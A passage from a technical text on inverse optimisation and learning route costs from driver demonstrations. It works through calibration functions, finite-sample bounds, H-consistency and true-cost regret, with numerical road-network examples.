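A calibrated surrogate can still be impractical if its calibration function is tiny. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* calculates this function exactly for a quadratic surrogate that gives a score f to each of k possible outputs:

S(f, y) = (1/2k) × the sum over all outputs y′ of (f_y′ + L(y′, y))²

Suppose a route has 20 binary choices, so k is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The task loss is either the exact-match loss, which is 1 for any error, or the normalised Hamming loss, which is the share of choices that are wrong. Each complete path can have its own unconstrained score, or its score can be a sum of terms for the individual choices.

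| Task loss | Scores | H(ε) | Value for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Free for each path | ε²/(4k) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Share of wrong choices | Free for each path | Between ε²/(4k) and ε²/(2k) | 2.4 to 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Share of wrong choices | Sum over choices | ε²/(8T), with T = 20 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last value is about 26,000 times the first, but the two apply to different targets. For exact matches, an excess of 0.1 means that the share of routes with at least one wrong choice is ten percentage points higher, while for the Hamming loss it means two more wrong choices per route on average. The expression ε²/(8T) also appeared above, but there ε was measured in edges and the surrogate had a different scale.

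The worst case for exact matches shows where the factor of k comes from. Suppose 55 per cent of drivers take one path and 45 per cent take another. The ideal scores of these two paths differ by 0.1, so moving each score 0.05 toward the other is enough to produce a tie and possibly the wrong plan. The scores of the other million or so paths stay correct, so the squared error averaged over all k paths is very small.

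When the scores are sums over choices, an error in one term changes the score of every path, so it affects the average. The worst case is now a 55 per cent majority at each of the 20 choices, with the planner choosing against the majority every time.

Multiplying the exact-match surrogate by k would remove the factor from H without making training easier. Osokin and colleagues therefore combine H with a bound on how fast stochastic gradient descent reduces the surrogate. For a fixed target, their bound on the number of training steps grows as k⁴ for exact matches and as T⁸ for the Hamming loss with summed scores. Increasing the number of choices from 10 to 20 multiplies the first bound by about a trillion and the second by 256. This difference in growth is a good reason to judge routes by their edges, although neither bound is a realistic forecast of how many demonstrations a learner needs.

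When path scores are built from edge costs, they can't vary independently, because paths that share an edge share its cost. This restriction suits path mismatch as the task loss. With exact match as the task loss, it removes the calibration guarantee, because the quadratic surrogate then has to represent a separate probability for every complete path.

### Work per training step

The calibrated losses also differ in how much computation each demonstration requires.

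| Loss | Work for one training step | Decoding on a new trip |
|---|---|---|
| Structured hinge, for comparison | One planner call | Cheapest path |
| Max-min-margin | Solve a game, by repeated projections or planner calls | Cheapest path, or the predictor's mix |
| Restricted-max-margin | Maximise over the populations that make y a best plan | Cheapest path |
| Log-likelihood | Two passes over the map | Two passes, then plan on the marginals |
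| Perturbed planner | One planner call per draw of the noise | Many draws, then plan on the marginals |
| Projected quadratic | Several planner calls | Several planner calls, then plan on the marginals |
| Ordinary squared loss | No planner call | Plan on 1 + c |

For the max-min-margin loss, Nowak-Vila and colleagues solve the inner game approximately and reuse the solution from one training step to the next. Each step takes a constant number of projections, and each projection takes at most as much computation as the planner call for the hinge loss. Total computation grows linearly with the number of training examples, whereas for the earlier adversarial algorithms they cite, it grew at least quadratically for the same statistical accuracy.

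On a map without loops, the game is also a linear program. Its variables are the adversary's share μ_e on each edge and a distance for each junction. The distances may rise by at most 1 − μ_e along an edge, so the largest possible distance from start to goal is the predictor's lowest mismatch. Adding the constraint that the demonstrated path is as short as this distance turns the program into the restricted loss. Nowak-Vila and colleagues had left open whether the restricted maximisation is tractable for particular structured problems. It is tractable for path mismatch on maps without loops, although solving a general linear program is much slower than running Dijkstra's algorithm.

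The Frank–Wolfe algorithm can compute the projected quadratic loss using the planner. It starts from one path, calls the planner on edge costs c_e + μ_e, moves the current mixture part of the way towards the returned path, and repeats. If the learned costs c_e are nonnegative, these edge costs are too, so Dijkstra's algorithm works without modification.

With the ordinary squared loss, the network predicts each edge's usage p_e directly, so training requires no planning. The learned cost c is −p_e for each edge, so planning on 1 + c gives the Bayes-optimal plan if the predictions are exact. But the network has to learn how drivers use each edge for every combination of start and goal. The log-likelihood and perturbed-planner losses use the map to compute different marginals for each trip from one set of edge costs, so demonstrations of trips to one destination can also inform the costs for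 another.

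## From a finite set of demonstrations to new problems

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that training reaches the lowest possible surrogate risk over every context and demonstration that could occur. In practice, a learner has a finite number of recorded paths, stops the optimiser at some point and can choose only among the cost functions its model can represent. Each of these limits can add to the excess surrogate risk. The calibration function converts the total into a bound on the excess mismatch.

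### The chain of errors

For a cost function c, let Ŝ(c) be its average surrogate loss on the n training demonstrations and S̄(c) its surrogate risk on new ones. Let F be the class of cost functions that the model can represent, c_F the one in F with the lowest risk, ĉ the one that training returns, and S̄* the lowest risk of any cost function at all. Then

S̄(ĉ) − S̄* = [S̄(ĉ) − Ŝ(ĉ)] + [Ŝ(ĉ) − Ŝ(c_F)] + [Ŝ(c_F) − S̄(c_F)] + [S̄(c_F) − S̄*]

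The two bracketed terms that compare Ŝ with S̄ for the same cost function are sampling errors. They shrink as n grows if the demonstrations are independent draws from the distribution that the new contexts will follow. Ten thousand trips by fifty drivers are not all independent, and trips in one city may be a poor guide to trips in another. For c_F, which does not depend on the data, a standard bound for averages of independent draws is enough. The trained ĉ is harder to bound because training chose it for its low loss on these same demonstrations. A bound therefore usually has to hold for all cost functions in F at once, and it gets weaker as F gets larger.

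The difference Ŝ(ĉ) − Ŝ(c_F) is at most the optimisation error, the amount by which the average loss after training exceeds the lowest average loss in F. A penalty on the weights adds at most (λ/2)‖w_F‖² to this bound, where w_F holds the weights of c_F. When costs are linear and the surrogate is convex, one can bound the optimisation error in advance. Ratliff and colleagues prove that subgradient steps of constant size α, with α at most 1/λ, end up within C√(α/λ) of the best weights, where C is the greatest length of a subgradient. Quartering α halves this bound. Neural networks have no comparable general guarantee.

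The last bracket, S̄(c_F) − S̄*, is the approximation error, and more data does not reduce it. It is the increase in S̄ from combining the recorded features too simply, for example with a weighted sum when drivers avoid narrow roads only in the dark. An unrecorded feature instead raises S̄* itself.

The final step uses the calibration function to bound excess mismatch in terms of excess surrogate risk. This step assumes the surrogate is calibrated for the decoding rule in use.

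Suppose a maximum-entropy model plans on its edge marginals, the largest mismatch is 4, and the sampling, optimisation and approximation errors are 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.01 nats. These total 0.0125 nats, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the excess mismatch by 4 × √(2 × 0.0125), or about 0.63 edges. Unlimited data and computing time would lower this bound only to 0.57. A richer cost function could reduce the approximation error, but it would have more parameters to estimate and so a larger sampling error. The mismatch can be measured directly on held-out demonstrations, so the bound is mainly useful for deciding which error to reduce.

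### When the expert always takes the cheapest path

In the case Fatemi and colleagues study, there is no approximation error, because the expert always takes the single lowest-cost path under a cost function from the learner's own class. There is also no optimisation error, because the learner finds weights that explain every demonstration exactly.

Let F(y) be the feature totals of path y. A demonstration of y tells the learner that the expert's weights w satisfy

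w·F(y) ≤ w·F(y′) for every path y′ in the same context

Since contexts are random, each demonstration is a random constraint on w. The weight vectors that satisfy all n constraints form a cone, and the learner needs a rule for choosing among them. Fatemi and colleagues fix the scale of w, for example by setting one weight to 1, and then minimise a convex function that has a unique minimum on the remaining set.

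They then apply a theorem by Campi and Garatti about optimisation under random constraints. A simple argument explains the result. With d weights to choose, at most d of the demonstrations determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. If we leave out one of n + 1 demonstrations at random and train on the rest, the learned weights can violate the omitted constraint only if it was one of the d or fewer that determined the solution for all n + 1. The chance of this is at most d/(n + 1), which is about 2 per cent for 20 weights and 1,000 demonstrations.

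That figure is an average over training sets. For a guarantee about the training set at hand, let β be the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. If n is greater than 2(d + log(1/β)), then with probability at least 1 − β,

chance that the learned cost excludes the expert's path ≤ (2/n)(d + log(1/β))

With d = 20, n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.002 × (20 + 3.0), or about 0.046. For at least 95 per cent of training sets of this size, the learned weights therefore exclude the expert's path in at most 4.6 per cent of new contexts. The theorem's exact condition, a sum of binomial probabilities, lowers this bound to about 2.8 per cent. Neither figure depends on the size of the map or the number of possible paths.

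### Ties, and a margin that removes them

In the bound, a learned cost function counts as correct whenever the expert's path is among the lowest-cost paths, even if the planner returns a different path with the same cost.

Fatemi and colleagues use a small example to show that the bound can then mean little. In a road version of it, the expert always takes the ring road first, then crosses a river by the tunnel in rush hour and by the bridge at other times. Weights that assign a cost only to leaving the ring road are consistent with any number of these demonstrations, because the expert's path always has the lowest cost. But these weights give the bridge and the tunnel the same cost. If half of all trips are in rush hour and the planner always breaks the tie in favour of the bridge, it chooses the wrong crossing half the time.

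These weights lie on the boundary of the cone. Fatemi and colleagues avoid the boundary by using the incenter, a rule that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues proposed. The demonstrated path now has to beat each rival by the distance between their feature totals:

w·(F(y′) − F(y)) ≥ ‖F(y′) − F(y)‖ for every other path y′

Dividing both sides by the right-hand side shows that w must be at least one unit from any weights under which the demonstrated path ties with a rival. The shortest such w points in the direction within the cone that is farthest from all ties. In the example, the bridge and the tunnel have different features, so they can no longer have the same cost.

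With this estimator, the same numbers guarantee that in all but 4.6 per cent of new contexts, the expert's path is the only minimum-cost path, so the planner returns it however it breaks ties. The theorem requires the cone to have an interior, which it always does when each context has finitely many paths and the expert's best path is unique.

The incenter margin is hard to use with a route planner because the distance between feature totals is not a sum over edges, so a single planner call on altered costs cannot, in general, find the rival path that violates the margin most. The proof also works with the margin from maximum margin planning, because each constraint is still convex and scaling up the expert's weights satisfies any finite number of them. We can therefore minimise the length of w subject to zero hinge loss on every demonstration, use the planner to find violations, and get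 the same bound on the chance of returning a wrong path.

In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 parameters, the mismatch probability on new contexts fell roughly as 1/n, and the incenter estimator had the lowest mismatch in each case. Fatemi and colleagues also tried an algorithm that needs less computation. It repeatedly finds the most violated constraint and moves the weights just far enough to satisfy it. After n steps, it performed about as well as the exact solution without a margin. The theorem does not cover this algorithm, because its weights may still violate some training constraints. Extending the theory to approximate solutions remains an open problem.

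### How much better a learner could do

No learning algorithm can improve on the d/n rate in general. Fatemi and colleagues show that, for any algorithm, there is an expert and a distribution of contexts for which the error exceeds ε with appreciable probability unless n is at least a constant times d/ε. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations.

The difficult case in that result may depend on the algorithm. Fatemi and colleagues also construct one fixed case that is difficult for a family of estimators. In this case, the expert always takes the same action, and each demonstration confines the weights to a strip. The strips intersect in a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, around the true weights. An estimator that minimises a linear function picks a corner of this shape. Exactly d demonstrations determine the corner, so the estimator's error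 follows the binomial formula exactly. No fixed case can be difficult for every estimator, because a rule that happened to favour the true weights would make no errors. The incenter is not in this family, but the general lower bound applies to it. The construction is not a road network, so real route data may be easier.

A bound on the chance of choosing a wrong path also limits regret in true cost. If every path's vector of feature totals has norm at most C, a wrong path's true cost exceeds the best path's by at most 2C‖w*‖, where w* holds the expert's weights. The expected regret is therefore at most 2C‖w*‖ times the chance of a wrong path. If a learner refits its weights after every trip, its total regret over n trips grows only as d log(n/d), up to a slowly growing factor that depends on the required confidence.

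### Demonstrations that are not optimal

All of this assumes that the demonstrations contain no noise. If the data for Map 1 include one trip on each of the three routes in the same context, the only weights consistent with the data are those that make the routes tie. The cone then has no interior, and the incenter does not exist. A single wrong turn in an otherwise perfect data set can have the same effect.

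*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) keeps a rate of about d/n for some imperfect demonstrations by changing the goal. The learner looks for weights whose best path is at least as good as the demonstrated one on every component, such as time, toll and distance. If a driver takes 25 minutes and pays 3 euros when another route would take 20 minutes and cost 2 euros, planning the other route counts as a success. The chance of failing on a new problem is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors.

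The guarantee assumes that some weights give a unique best path of this kind in every context. This allows for careless drivers but not for drivers with different preferences. If one driver pays a toll to save time and another in the same context takes a slower route to avoid the toll, no single route is at least as good as both on time and toll. The guarantee also does not bound the mismatch between the planned and demonstrated paths, which may share no edges.

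### Learning from one trip at a time

Ratliff and colleagues proved an online guarantee for maximum margin planning in 2006. In each round, the learner receives a new map, plans a path with its current weights, and then receives the expert's path. It then takes one subgradient step on the structured hinge loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², with a step size of 1/(iλ) in round i. The theorem assumes that some weight vector u has zero hinge loss in every round, which means that u gives the expert's path a lower cost than every other path, by at least the full margin.

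The paper omits the proof for lack of space, but the main steps are standard.

1. The mismatch in each round is at most the hinge loss, and adding the penalty can only increase it.
2. The penalty gives each round's loss a minimum amount of curvature. A general theorem on online optimisation then keeps the learner's total loss within (1 + ln n)/λ of the total for any fixed weight vector.
3. The vector u has no hinge loss, so its total is only the penalty, which is at most nλ‖u‖².

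The total mismatch over n rounds is therefore at most

(1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖u‖²

With the paper's choice of λ = √(1 + ln n)/(‖u‖√n), this equals 2‖u‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The paper gives half this value, perhaps because the usual proof has an extra factor of one half in both terms. The paper also assumes only that the features in each state have length at most 1. The standard argument needs a bound on the subgradients, which are differences between the feature totals of whole paths, so the theorem seems to need bounded path totals as well.

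The expert may choose differently from one round to the next, and the maps need not come from any fixed distribution, as long as u exists. For a statement about new contexts, one has to add the assumption that the rounds are independent draws. The weights in round i depend only on earlier rounds, so the current context is new to them, and their expected hinge loss in that round equals their hinge risk. The hinge is convex, so the average of all n weight vectors has a hinge risk no higher than the average of their risks. Since the mismatch never exceeds the hinge,

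expected mismatch of the averaged weights on a new context ≤ 2‖u‖√((1 + ln n)/n)

If ‖u‖ is 10, this is 0.64 edges after 10,000 demonstrations and 0.077 after a million. The rate is much slower than the d/n rate of Fatemi and colleagues, but the bound depends on ‖u‖ rather than the number of weights. ‖u‖ is large when the features barely distinguish the expert's path from the alternatives. The bound also requires only one planner call per demonstration, whereas the d/n bound requires solving all the constraints exactly and at once.

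When no such u exists, the same argument adds the lowest attainable hinge risk to the bound. On Map 1 that risk is 4 and no plan has a mismatch above 4, so every plan satisfies the bound.

### Demonstrators who vary

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a finite-sample theory for the log-likelihood that does not require an optimal expert or even a correct model. It first compares two ways of fitting a reward function, which is the negative of a cost function. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning chooses the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy, when policies also earn a bonus for randomness. This bonus makes the best policy random. On a map with deterministic transitions, that policy produces the exponential path distribution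 of the maximum-entropy method.

The likelihood and min-max objectives are equal when averaged over the whole population. On a finite data set, they differ by a term that measures luck by comparing the state an agent reached with the average state its action could have led to. For example, a driver whose ferry was cancelled had bad luck, but such differences average out over many drivers. When transitions are random, this term can make the likelihood objective non-convex, while the min-max objective stays convex for linear rewards.

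On a road map where each turn always leads to the intended road, the only randomness is in which trips the data include. The log-likelihood loss uses log Z for each recorded trip, while the min-max version uses the average of log Z over all possible trips. The two are identical when the map, start and goal are fixed.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then study the divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learned one. For rewards that are linear in d features, they prove that

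divergence of the learned model ≤ divergence of the best model in the class + a term that falls as 1/n

up to constant factors and with high probability. The proof uses the fact that the curvature of the loss changes slowly near its minimum, so the loss behaves almost like a quadratic there. The theorem assumes bounded features and weights, enough demonstrations, and features that distinguish every direction in which the weights can change. Earlier guarantees for the excess risk fell only as 1/√n.

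When the class contains the true model and transitions are predictable, classical theory gives an expected excess divergence of about d/(2n) for large n. With d = 20 features and n = 1,000 demonstrations, that is 0.01 nats. If routes have four edges and planning uses the edge marginals, Pinsker's inequality then bounds the expected excess mismatch by 0.57 edges. Reducing the bound to 0.1 edges takes about 32,000 demonstrations, because the bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence and so shrinks as 1/√n.

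If the class does not contain the true model, the excess over the best model still falls as 1/n, possibly with a larger constant, but the best model's own divergence remains. If that divergence is 0.05 nats, the bound on mismatch cannot fall below 1.26 edges, even with unlimited data.

The theorem also describes a random draw from the learned model, whereas a planner returns one cheapest path. On Map 2, planning on the learned cost gave the wrong route even with zero divergence. A small divergence is enough for this kind of planning only when the most probable route is also the best plan. On Map 1, A's probability exceeds B's by 0.08. For a model to reverse their order, its errors in the two probabilities must total at least 0.08, which by Pinsker's inequality requires a divergence of at least 0.0032 nats. Below that level, the planner returns A.

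Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that imitating actions directly has the same d/n rate when a policy with d parameters fits the expert. The statistical case for learning a reward is therefore that a few reward weights may describe an expert whose policy would need many parameters. They give only theoretical results and leave tests on practical problems to future work.

### When one set of weights has to serve every context

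Calibration theory assumes that training can choose costs freely in each context. When contexts share weights, minimising a calibrated surrogate can lead to the worse of two cost functions, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Suppose the model has a single weight w, the extra cost of a kilometre of motorway, which may be negative. Each trip offers two routes that are otherwise equal, and predicting the wrong one gives a loss of 1. Drivers take the route with 1 km less motorway on 60 per cent of trips and the route with 3 km more on the other 40 per cent. A positive w predicts the first kind of trip correctly and a negative w the second, so the best choice is positive.

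The hinge loss and the log-likelihood both give a negative weight. The margin is w on the first kind of trip, which makes up 60 per cent of trips, and −3w on the second, which makes up the other 40 per cent. Lowering w from zero by a small amount g raises the hinge loss by g on the first kind and reduces it by 3g on the second, for an average change of −0.6g. The hinge risk is lowest at w = −1/3, and the log-likelihood is highest at about w = −0.30. With a negative weight the planner is wrong on 60 per cent of trips, compared with 40 per cent for a positive weight. This happens because the features differ more on the second kind of trip, so those trips influence the weight more.

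This is consistent with the chain of errors. The lowest hinge risk is 0.8 with one shared weight and would be zero if each kind of trip could have its own costs, so the approximation error is 0.8. For two routes, the excess task risk is at most the excess hinge risk, and the excess task risk here is 0.6, which is below 0.8.

### When the class contains a perfect cost function

A calibrated loss can fail even if some cost function in the class makes no errors. Long and Servedio prove this in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, and their construction is easy to restate as an example about roads.

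An expert departs at one of eight times, three hours apart, and chooses among eight parallel roads, each a single edge. The expert uses a different road at each time. The features are the two coordinates of the hour hand on a 24-hour clock face, and each road has its own two weights. The departure times alternate between busy and quiet, with each busy time accounting for 20 per cent of trips and each quiet time for 5 per cent. If each road's weights point towards the hour when the expert uses it, that road scores 1 at that hour and the two neighbouring roads score 0.71, so a linear model can predict the expert's choice at every departure time.

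Minimising the ordinary squared loss from the previous section does not find it. This loss fits each road's usage separately, and the best linear fit predicts a usage of 0.4 for a busy road at its own hour but only 0.1 for a quiet road at its own hour. At a quiet hour, the two neighbouring busy roads each have a predicted usage of 0.4 × 0.71, or 0.28, so the planner takes a wrong road at all four quiet hours, which make up 20 per cent of trips. An unrestricted model would minimise the same loss by predicting a usage of 1 for the right road and 0 for the others, but linear functions of the clock position cannot do this.

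The hinge loss compares roads with one another instead of fitting each separately. Multiplying the perfect model's weights by 3.5 gives every demonstrated road a margin above 1, so the hinge loss is zero. Long and Servedio prove that if a class of scoring functions allows such rescaling and contains a perfect model, minimizing the multiclass hinge loss also brings the classification error to zero. Such classes include neural networks without a squashing function at the output. The same reasoning covers the log-likelihood over paths. If some costs in the class always give the expert's path the strictly lowest total cost, scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and a loss near zero means the mismatch is also near zero.

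Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with 10 classes, 100 input features and 10,000 training examples that a linear model could classify perfectly. Over five runs, average test accuracy was 94.4 per cent for the hinge loss and 87.5 per cent for a calibrated logistic loss that scores each class separately. Zhang and Agarwal find that a better choice of scoring functions can repair some of these calibrated losses. The set of scoring functions then has to be rich enough for the surrogate as well as for the predictions.

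### Bounds that take the class into account

H-consistency bounds compare the learned model with the best one in its class, where H stands for the class. Their general form is

excess task risk within the class + task gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk within the class + surrogate gap)

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. Each gap, called a minimizability gap, is the lowest risk of a single function from the class, minus the average of the lowest risks when a different function may serve each context. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes such bounds as much stronger than H-consistency, which only describes what happens in the limit.

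In the motorway example, the best single weight is wrong on 40 per cent of trips, but separate weights for the two kinds of trip would never be wrong, so the task gap is 0.4. The surrogate gap for the hinge is 0.8. Training finds the weight with the lowest hinge risk in the class, but its task risk is 0.2 above the best in the class. With Γ(t) = t, the bound is 0.2 + 0.4 ≤ 0 + 0.8. The bound accounts for the class correctly, but the surrogate gap is too large for it to rule out the wrong weight.

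*Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves that widely used surrogates for structured outputs have no non-trivial bound of this kind, and proposes new families of losses that have one. These bounds involve a square root, like the one from Pinsker's inequality. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) aims for a linear bound with a smooth loss. For two outputs, the loss is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and follows a smooth curve, such as the logistic loss, outside that range. The square root comes from the loss's curvature near a tie, which the straight part removes.

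For structured outputs, Mohri and Zhong sum this loss over all pairs of outputs, with weights that depend on how similar each output is to the demonstrated one. They state as a theorem that the excess task risk plus its gap is at most the excess surrogate risk plus its gap. The proof assumes that one set of scores can give every pair its own best margin, which is generally impossible with three or more outputs.

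Suppose three routes, A, B and C, share no edges and have shares of 0.455, 0.445 and 0.10, and the mismatch is divided by 4 so that a wrong route counts as 1. With the logistic curve, the best margin for each pair is 1 plus the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, which gives 2.515 for A over C, 2.493 for B over C and 1.022 for A over B. These margins cannot all hold at once, because the first two put A only 0.022 ahead of B. If A and B tie with the best possible common lead over C, the excess surrogate risk is about 0.0009. The planner may then return B, whose excess task risk is 0.01, more than ten times what the theorem allows. At the exact minimum A still has the lowest cost, so the example contradicts the linear rate but not the consistency of the loss.

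The theorem also assumes that the class can assign any scores to a context's outputs, which edge costs on a larger road network cannot do. For structured outputs, Mohri and Zhong tested word tagging in sentences but not paths. In those experiments, sampling the sum over pairs made training up to 23 times faster than with the structured hinge.

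## When the task loss is the demonstrator's true cost

Most of the guarantees so far bound the number of edges on which a plan differs from a demonstration. A user who wants routes that have low cost under the driver's own cost function needs a bound on true-cost regret instead. Any such bound requires an assumption about the hidden cost function c* or about how drivers deviate from it.

### From mismatch to regret

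Suppose that the planned path ŷ and the demonstrated path y have the same number of edges, and that every true edge cost lies between a and a + R. The edges that both paths use cancel when we subtract one cost from the other. If the mismatch is k, then k edges appear only in ŷ and k only in y. Those in ŷ cost at most k(a + R), and those in y cost at least ka, so

c*·ŷ − c*·y ≤ R × L(ŷ, y)

If the demonstrator is optimal, the left-hand side is the regret. The inequality also holds on average, so if true edge times range from 1 to 4 minutes and plans miss 0.5 edges on average, the expected regret is at most 1.5 minutes. The bound grows by ja if the plan has j more edges than the demonstration.

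In the earlier ferry example, the plan replaces one edge with a ferry that takes 15 minutes longer, so the regret is 15 minutes and R is at least 15. If R = 15, the bound is exact. But for the route that shares no edges with the driver's, the same R gives a bound of 60 minutes, although the regret is 1 minute.

A path can have small regret and still have a large mismatch with the demonstrated path. On a regular street grid where every block has the same cost, a trip of ten blocks east and ten blocks north has 184,756 shortest paths. All have zero regret, yet two of them can differ on all 20 edges. Training on mismatch on this grid means trying to reproduce choices that do not matter to the driver.

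The derivation doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal, so for imperfect drivers the expected regret is at most the drivers' own average regret plus R times the expected mismatch. This bound is weak when drivers disagree. On Map 1 the lowest attainable mismatch is 2.40 edges, so the mismatch term is at least 2.4R, while the costs of any two plans on that map differ by at most 4R.

### The best plan for mismatch can have higher regret

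On Map 2, log-likelihood training gives A a cost of 4 and B a cost of 4.223, so the planner returns A. Planning on the edge marginals returns B, which has the lower expected mismatch.

If all drivers share one cost function and their errors follow the exponential path model exactly, the learned route costs equal the true ones, up to a constant and a choice of units. Route A has zero regret and B has a regret of 0.223, so the correction that helped with mismatch now increases the true cost. Drivers take the road shared by B and C more often than A only because it leads to two routes, both slightly worse than A.

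### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to bound the true cost without estimating it. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, so a path with feature totals F(y) costs w*·F(y) for some unknown weights w*. Let F̄ be the demonstrators' average totals and F(π) the average totals of a policy π, which may choose paths at random. The gap in expected true cost is

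w*·(F(π) − F̄) ≤ (largest absolute weight) × (sum of the absolute differences in the totals)

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) state that, for weights between −1 and 1, the gap is at most ε if the absolute differences add up to at most ε. The policy is then nearly as good as the expert's under every such cost function, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng point out that the learner may never find out which cost function is the true one.

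Their algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round it computes weights under which the expert most outperforms the policies found so far, plans with those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the list. A random mix of the policies can match F̄ even when no single one does.

Likelihood training also matches expected feature totals at its minimum, so Ziebart and colleagues claim the same performance guarantees for their distribution over decisions as for earlier methods. But the guarantee applies to a path sampled from the model, not to the lowest-cost path that a planner returns.

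An example with three routes shows the difference. The motorway takes 20 minutes and has a €10 toll, the trunk road takes 30 minutes and has a €4 toll, and the back road takes 44 minutes and has no toll. Drivers take them with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the average trip takes 29.5 minutes and the average toll is €5.40. The true cost of a route is its time in minutes plus v times its toll in euros, where v is unknown.

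A model with one weight for time and one for tolls can reproduce these probabilities exactly when fitted by maximizing the log-likelihood. Under the learned weights, one euro is equivalent to about one minute, so the motorway has the lowest learned cost.

| True value of v | Best route | Average driver | Random path from the model | Cheapest path under learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
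| 3 | 42.0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 44.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 70.0 |

For any v, the random path costs the same on average as the drivers' own choices. The planner's route is better than the average driver's when v is 1, but 4.3 minutes worse when v is 3. Drivers with v = 3 might still favour the motorway if, for example, signs at the junction direct strangers there. The path with the lowest learned cost always does at least as well as the average driver under the learned weights, but it may do worse under other weights.

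*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) shows that a learner can even do substantially better than the expert. In its game, the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the nonnegative weights that make the policy's cost as high as possible relative to the expert's. In the example, the learner's best mix takes the trunk road about 88 per cent of the time and the motorway about 12 per cent. It averages 28.8 minutes and €4.71, both less than the drivers' averages, so its expected cost is lower for every nonnegative v. The learner only has to know that time and tolls are both undesirable.

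With a finite number of recorded trips, F̄ is only an estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the resulting performance gap for every reward in the learner's class. One part of their bound comes from sampling and shrinks as 1/√n. In the three-route example, if v is at most 3, this part is about 2.2 minutes after 10,000 trips, at 95 per cent confidence. A second part comes from the bonus for randomness in maximum-entropy training, and matters only when a limit on the weights prevents the model from matching the totals exactly.

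These guarantees hold even if the model does not reproduce how often drivers take each path, but they require the true cost to depend only on the recorded features. If drivers also avoid the back road because it floods, a policy can match their time and tolls perfectly and still send far more trips down the flooded road than the drivers would make.

### A guarantee from imitating the whole trajectory

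A model that imitates the expert's complete trajectories closely enough has a low true cost whether or not that cost is linear in any features. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove such a guarantee for behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance. On a road map, where each turn leads to a known road, this is

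H² = the sum of (√q_y − √p_y)² over all paths

where q_y and p_y are the expert's and the learned policy's probabilities of path y. Let V be the largest difference in true cost between two paths in the same context. For an expert who always takes the same path in a given context, the theorem states that

expected true cost of the learned policy − true cost of the expert ≤ 4V × H²

The expert does not have to be optimal. This is easy to see on a road map, where the factor of 4 is also unnecessary. If the learned policy takes the expert's path with probability p, its expected excess cost is at most V(1 − p). Here H² equals 2 − 2√p, which is at least 1 − p, so the expected excess cost is at most V·H².

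Since −log p is also at least 1 − p, the excess cost is at most V times the log-likelihood loss of the demonstrated path. For a planner that returns the single most probable path, the earlier bound on mismatch limits the excess cost to V × loss / log 2. If the average loss on new contexts is 0.05 nats and V is 15 minutes, the average excess is at most 0.75 minutes for the random path and 1.1 minutes for the planner. Both ways of choosing a path therefore keep the excess cost low when the expert is consistent.

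Earlier analyses of behaviour cloning bounded the share of single actions that were wrong, then multiplied it by V and by the number of steps. V itself usually grows with the number of steps, so the bound grew quadratically. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that a trajectory contains any error at all. For a finite class of policies that contains the expert's, their bound on the excess cost is

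8V × log(2 × number of policies / δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.14V, or 2.1 minutes if V is 15. The number of steps does not appear, although the class is usually much larger if every step has its own parameters. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the same total range, regret did not grow with the length of the task.

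For an expert who chooses at random, the leading term of the bound becomes √(6σ²H²). In a single context on a road map, σ² is the variance of the true cost over the routes that drivers take. In the three-route example with v = 3, σ² is 12.9, so an H² of 0.01 gives a leading term of 0.88 minutes. This term is zero if drivers choose only among routes of equal true cost. Otherwise the excess can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, which Foster and colleagues prove is unavoidable in general.

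This bound again covers only a policy that randomises as the drivers do. No bound of this form can hold for the lowest-cost path. The model in the table reproduces the drivers' probabilities exactly, so its Hellinger distance is zero, but when v is 3 the cost of the planner's route is still 4.3 minutes higher than the average driver's.

### Costs that are accurate on average

One could also try to learn c* itself and judge the learned costs ĉ by their average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this error can be very small even when optimising ĉ leads to large regret.

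Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes and a forest track to the same place takes 120. Only 0.1 per cent of the data concern the track. The learned costs are correct except for the track's, which is 10 minutes. Their average error over the data is 0.001 × 110 = 0.11 minutes, but the planner takes the track, with a regret of 100 minutes. The error hardly affects the average because the track is rare in the data, but the planner chooses the route with the lowest learned cost, however rare that route is.

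With enough coverage, a small error does guarantee small regret. Let y* be the best path and ŷ the planned one. Since ĉ·ŷ is at most ĉ·y*, the regret is at most the sum of the absolute cost errors over the edges that only one of these paths uses. If each edge accounts for at least a share s of the data, then

regret ≤ average error / s

On a network with 300,000 road segments, s is at most 1/300,000, so this bound guarantees a regret below one minute only if the average error is below 0.0002 seconds.

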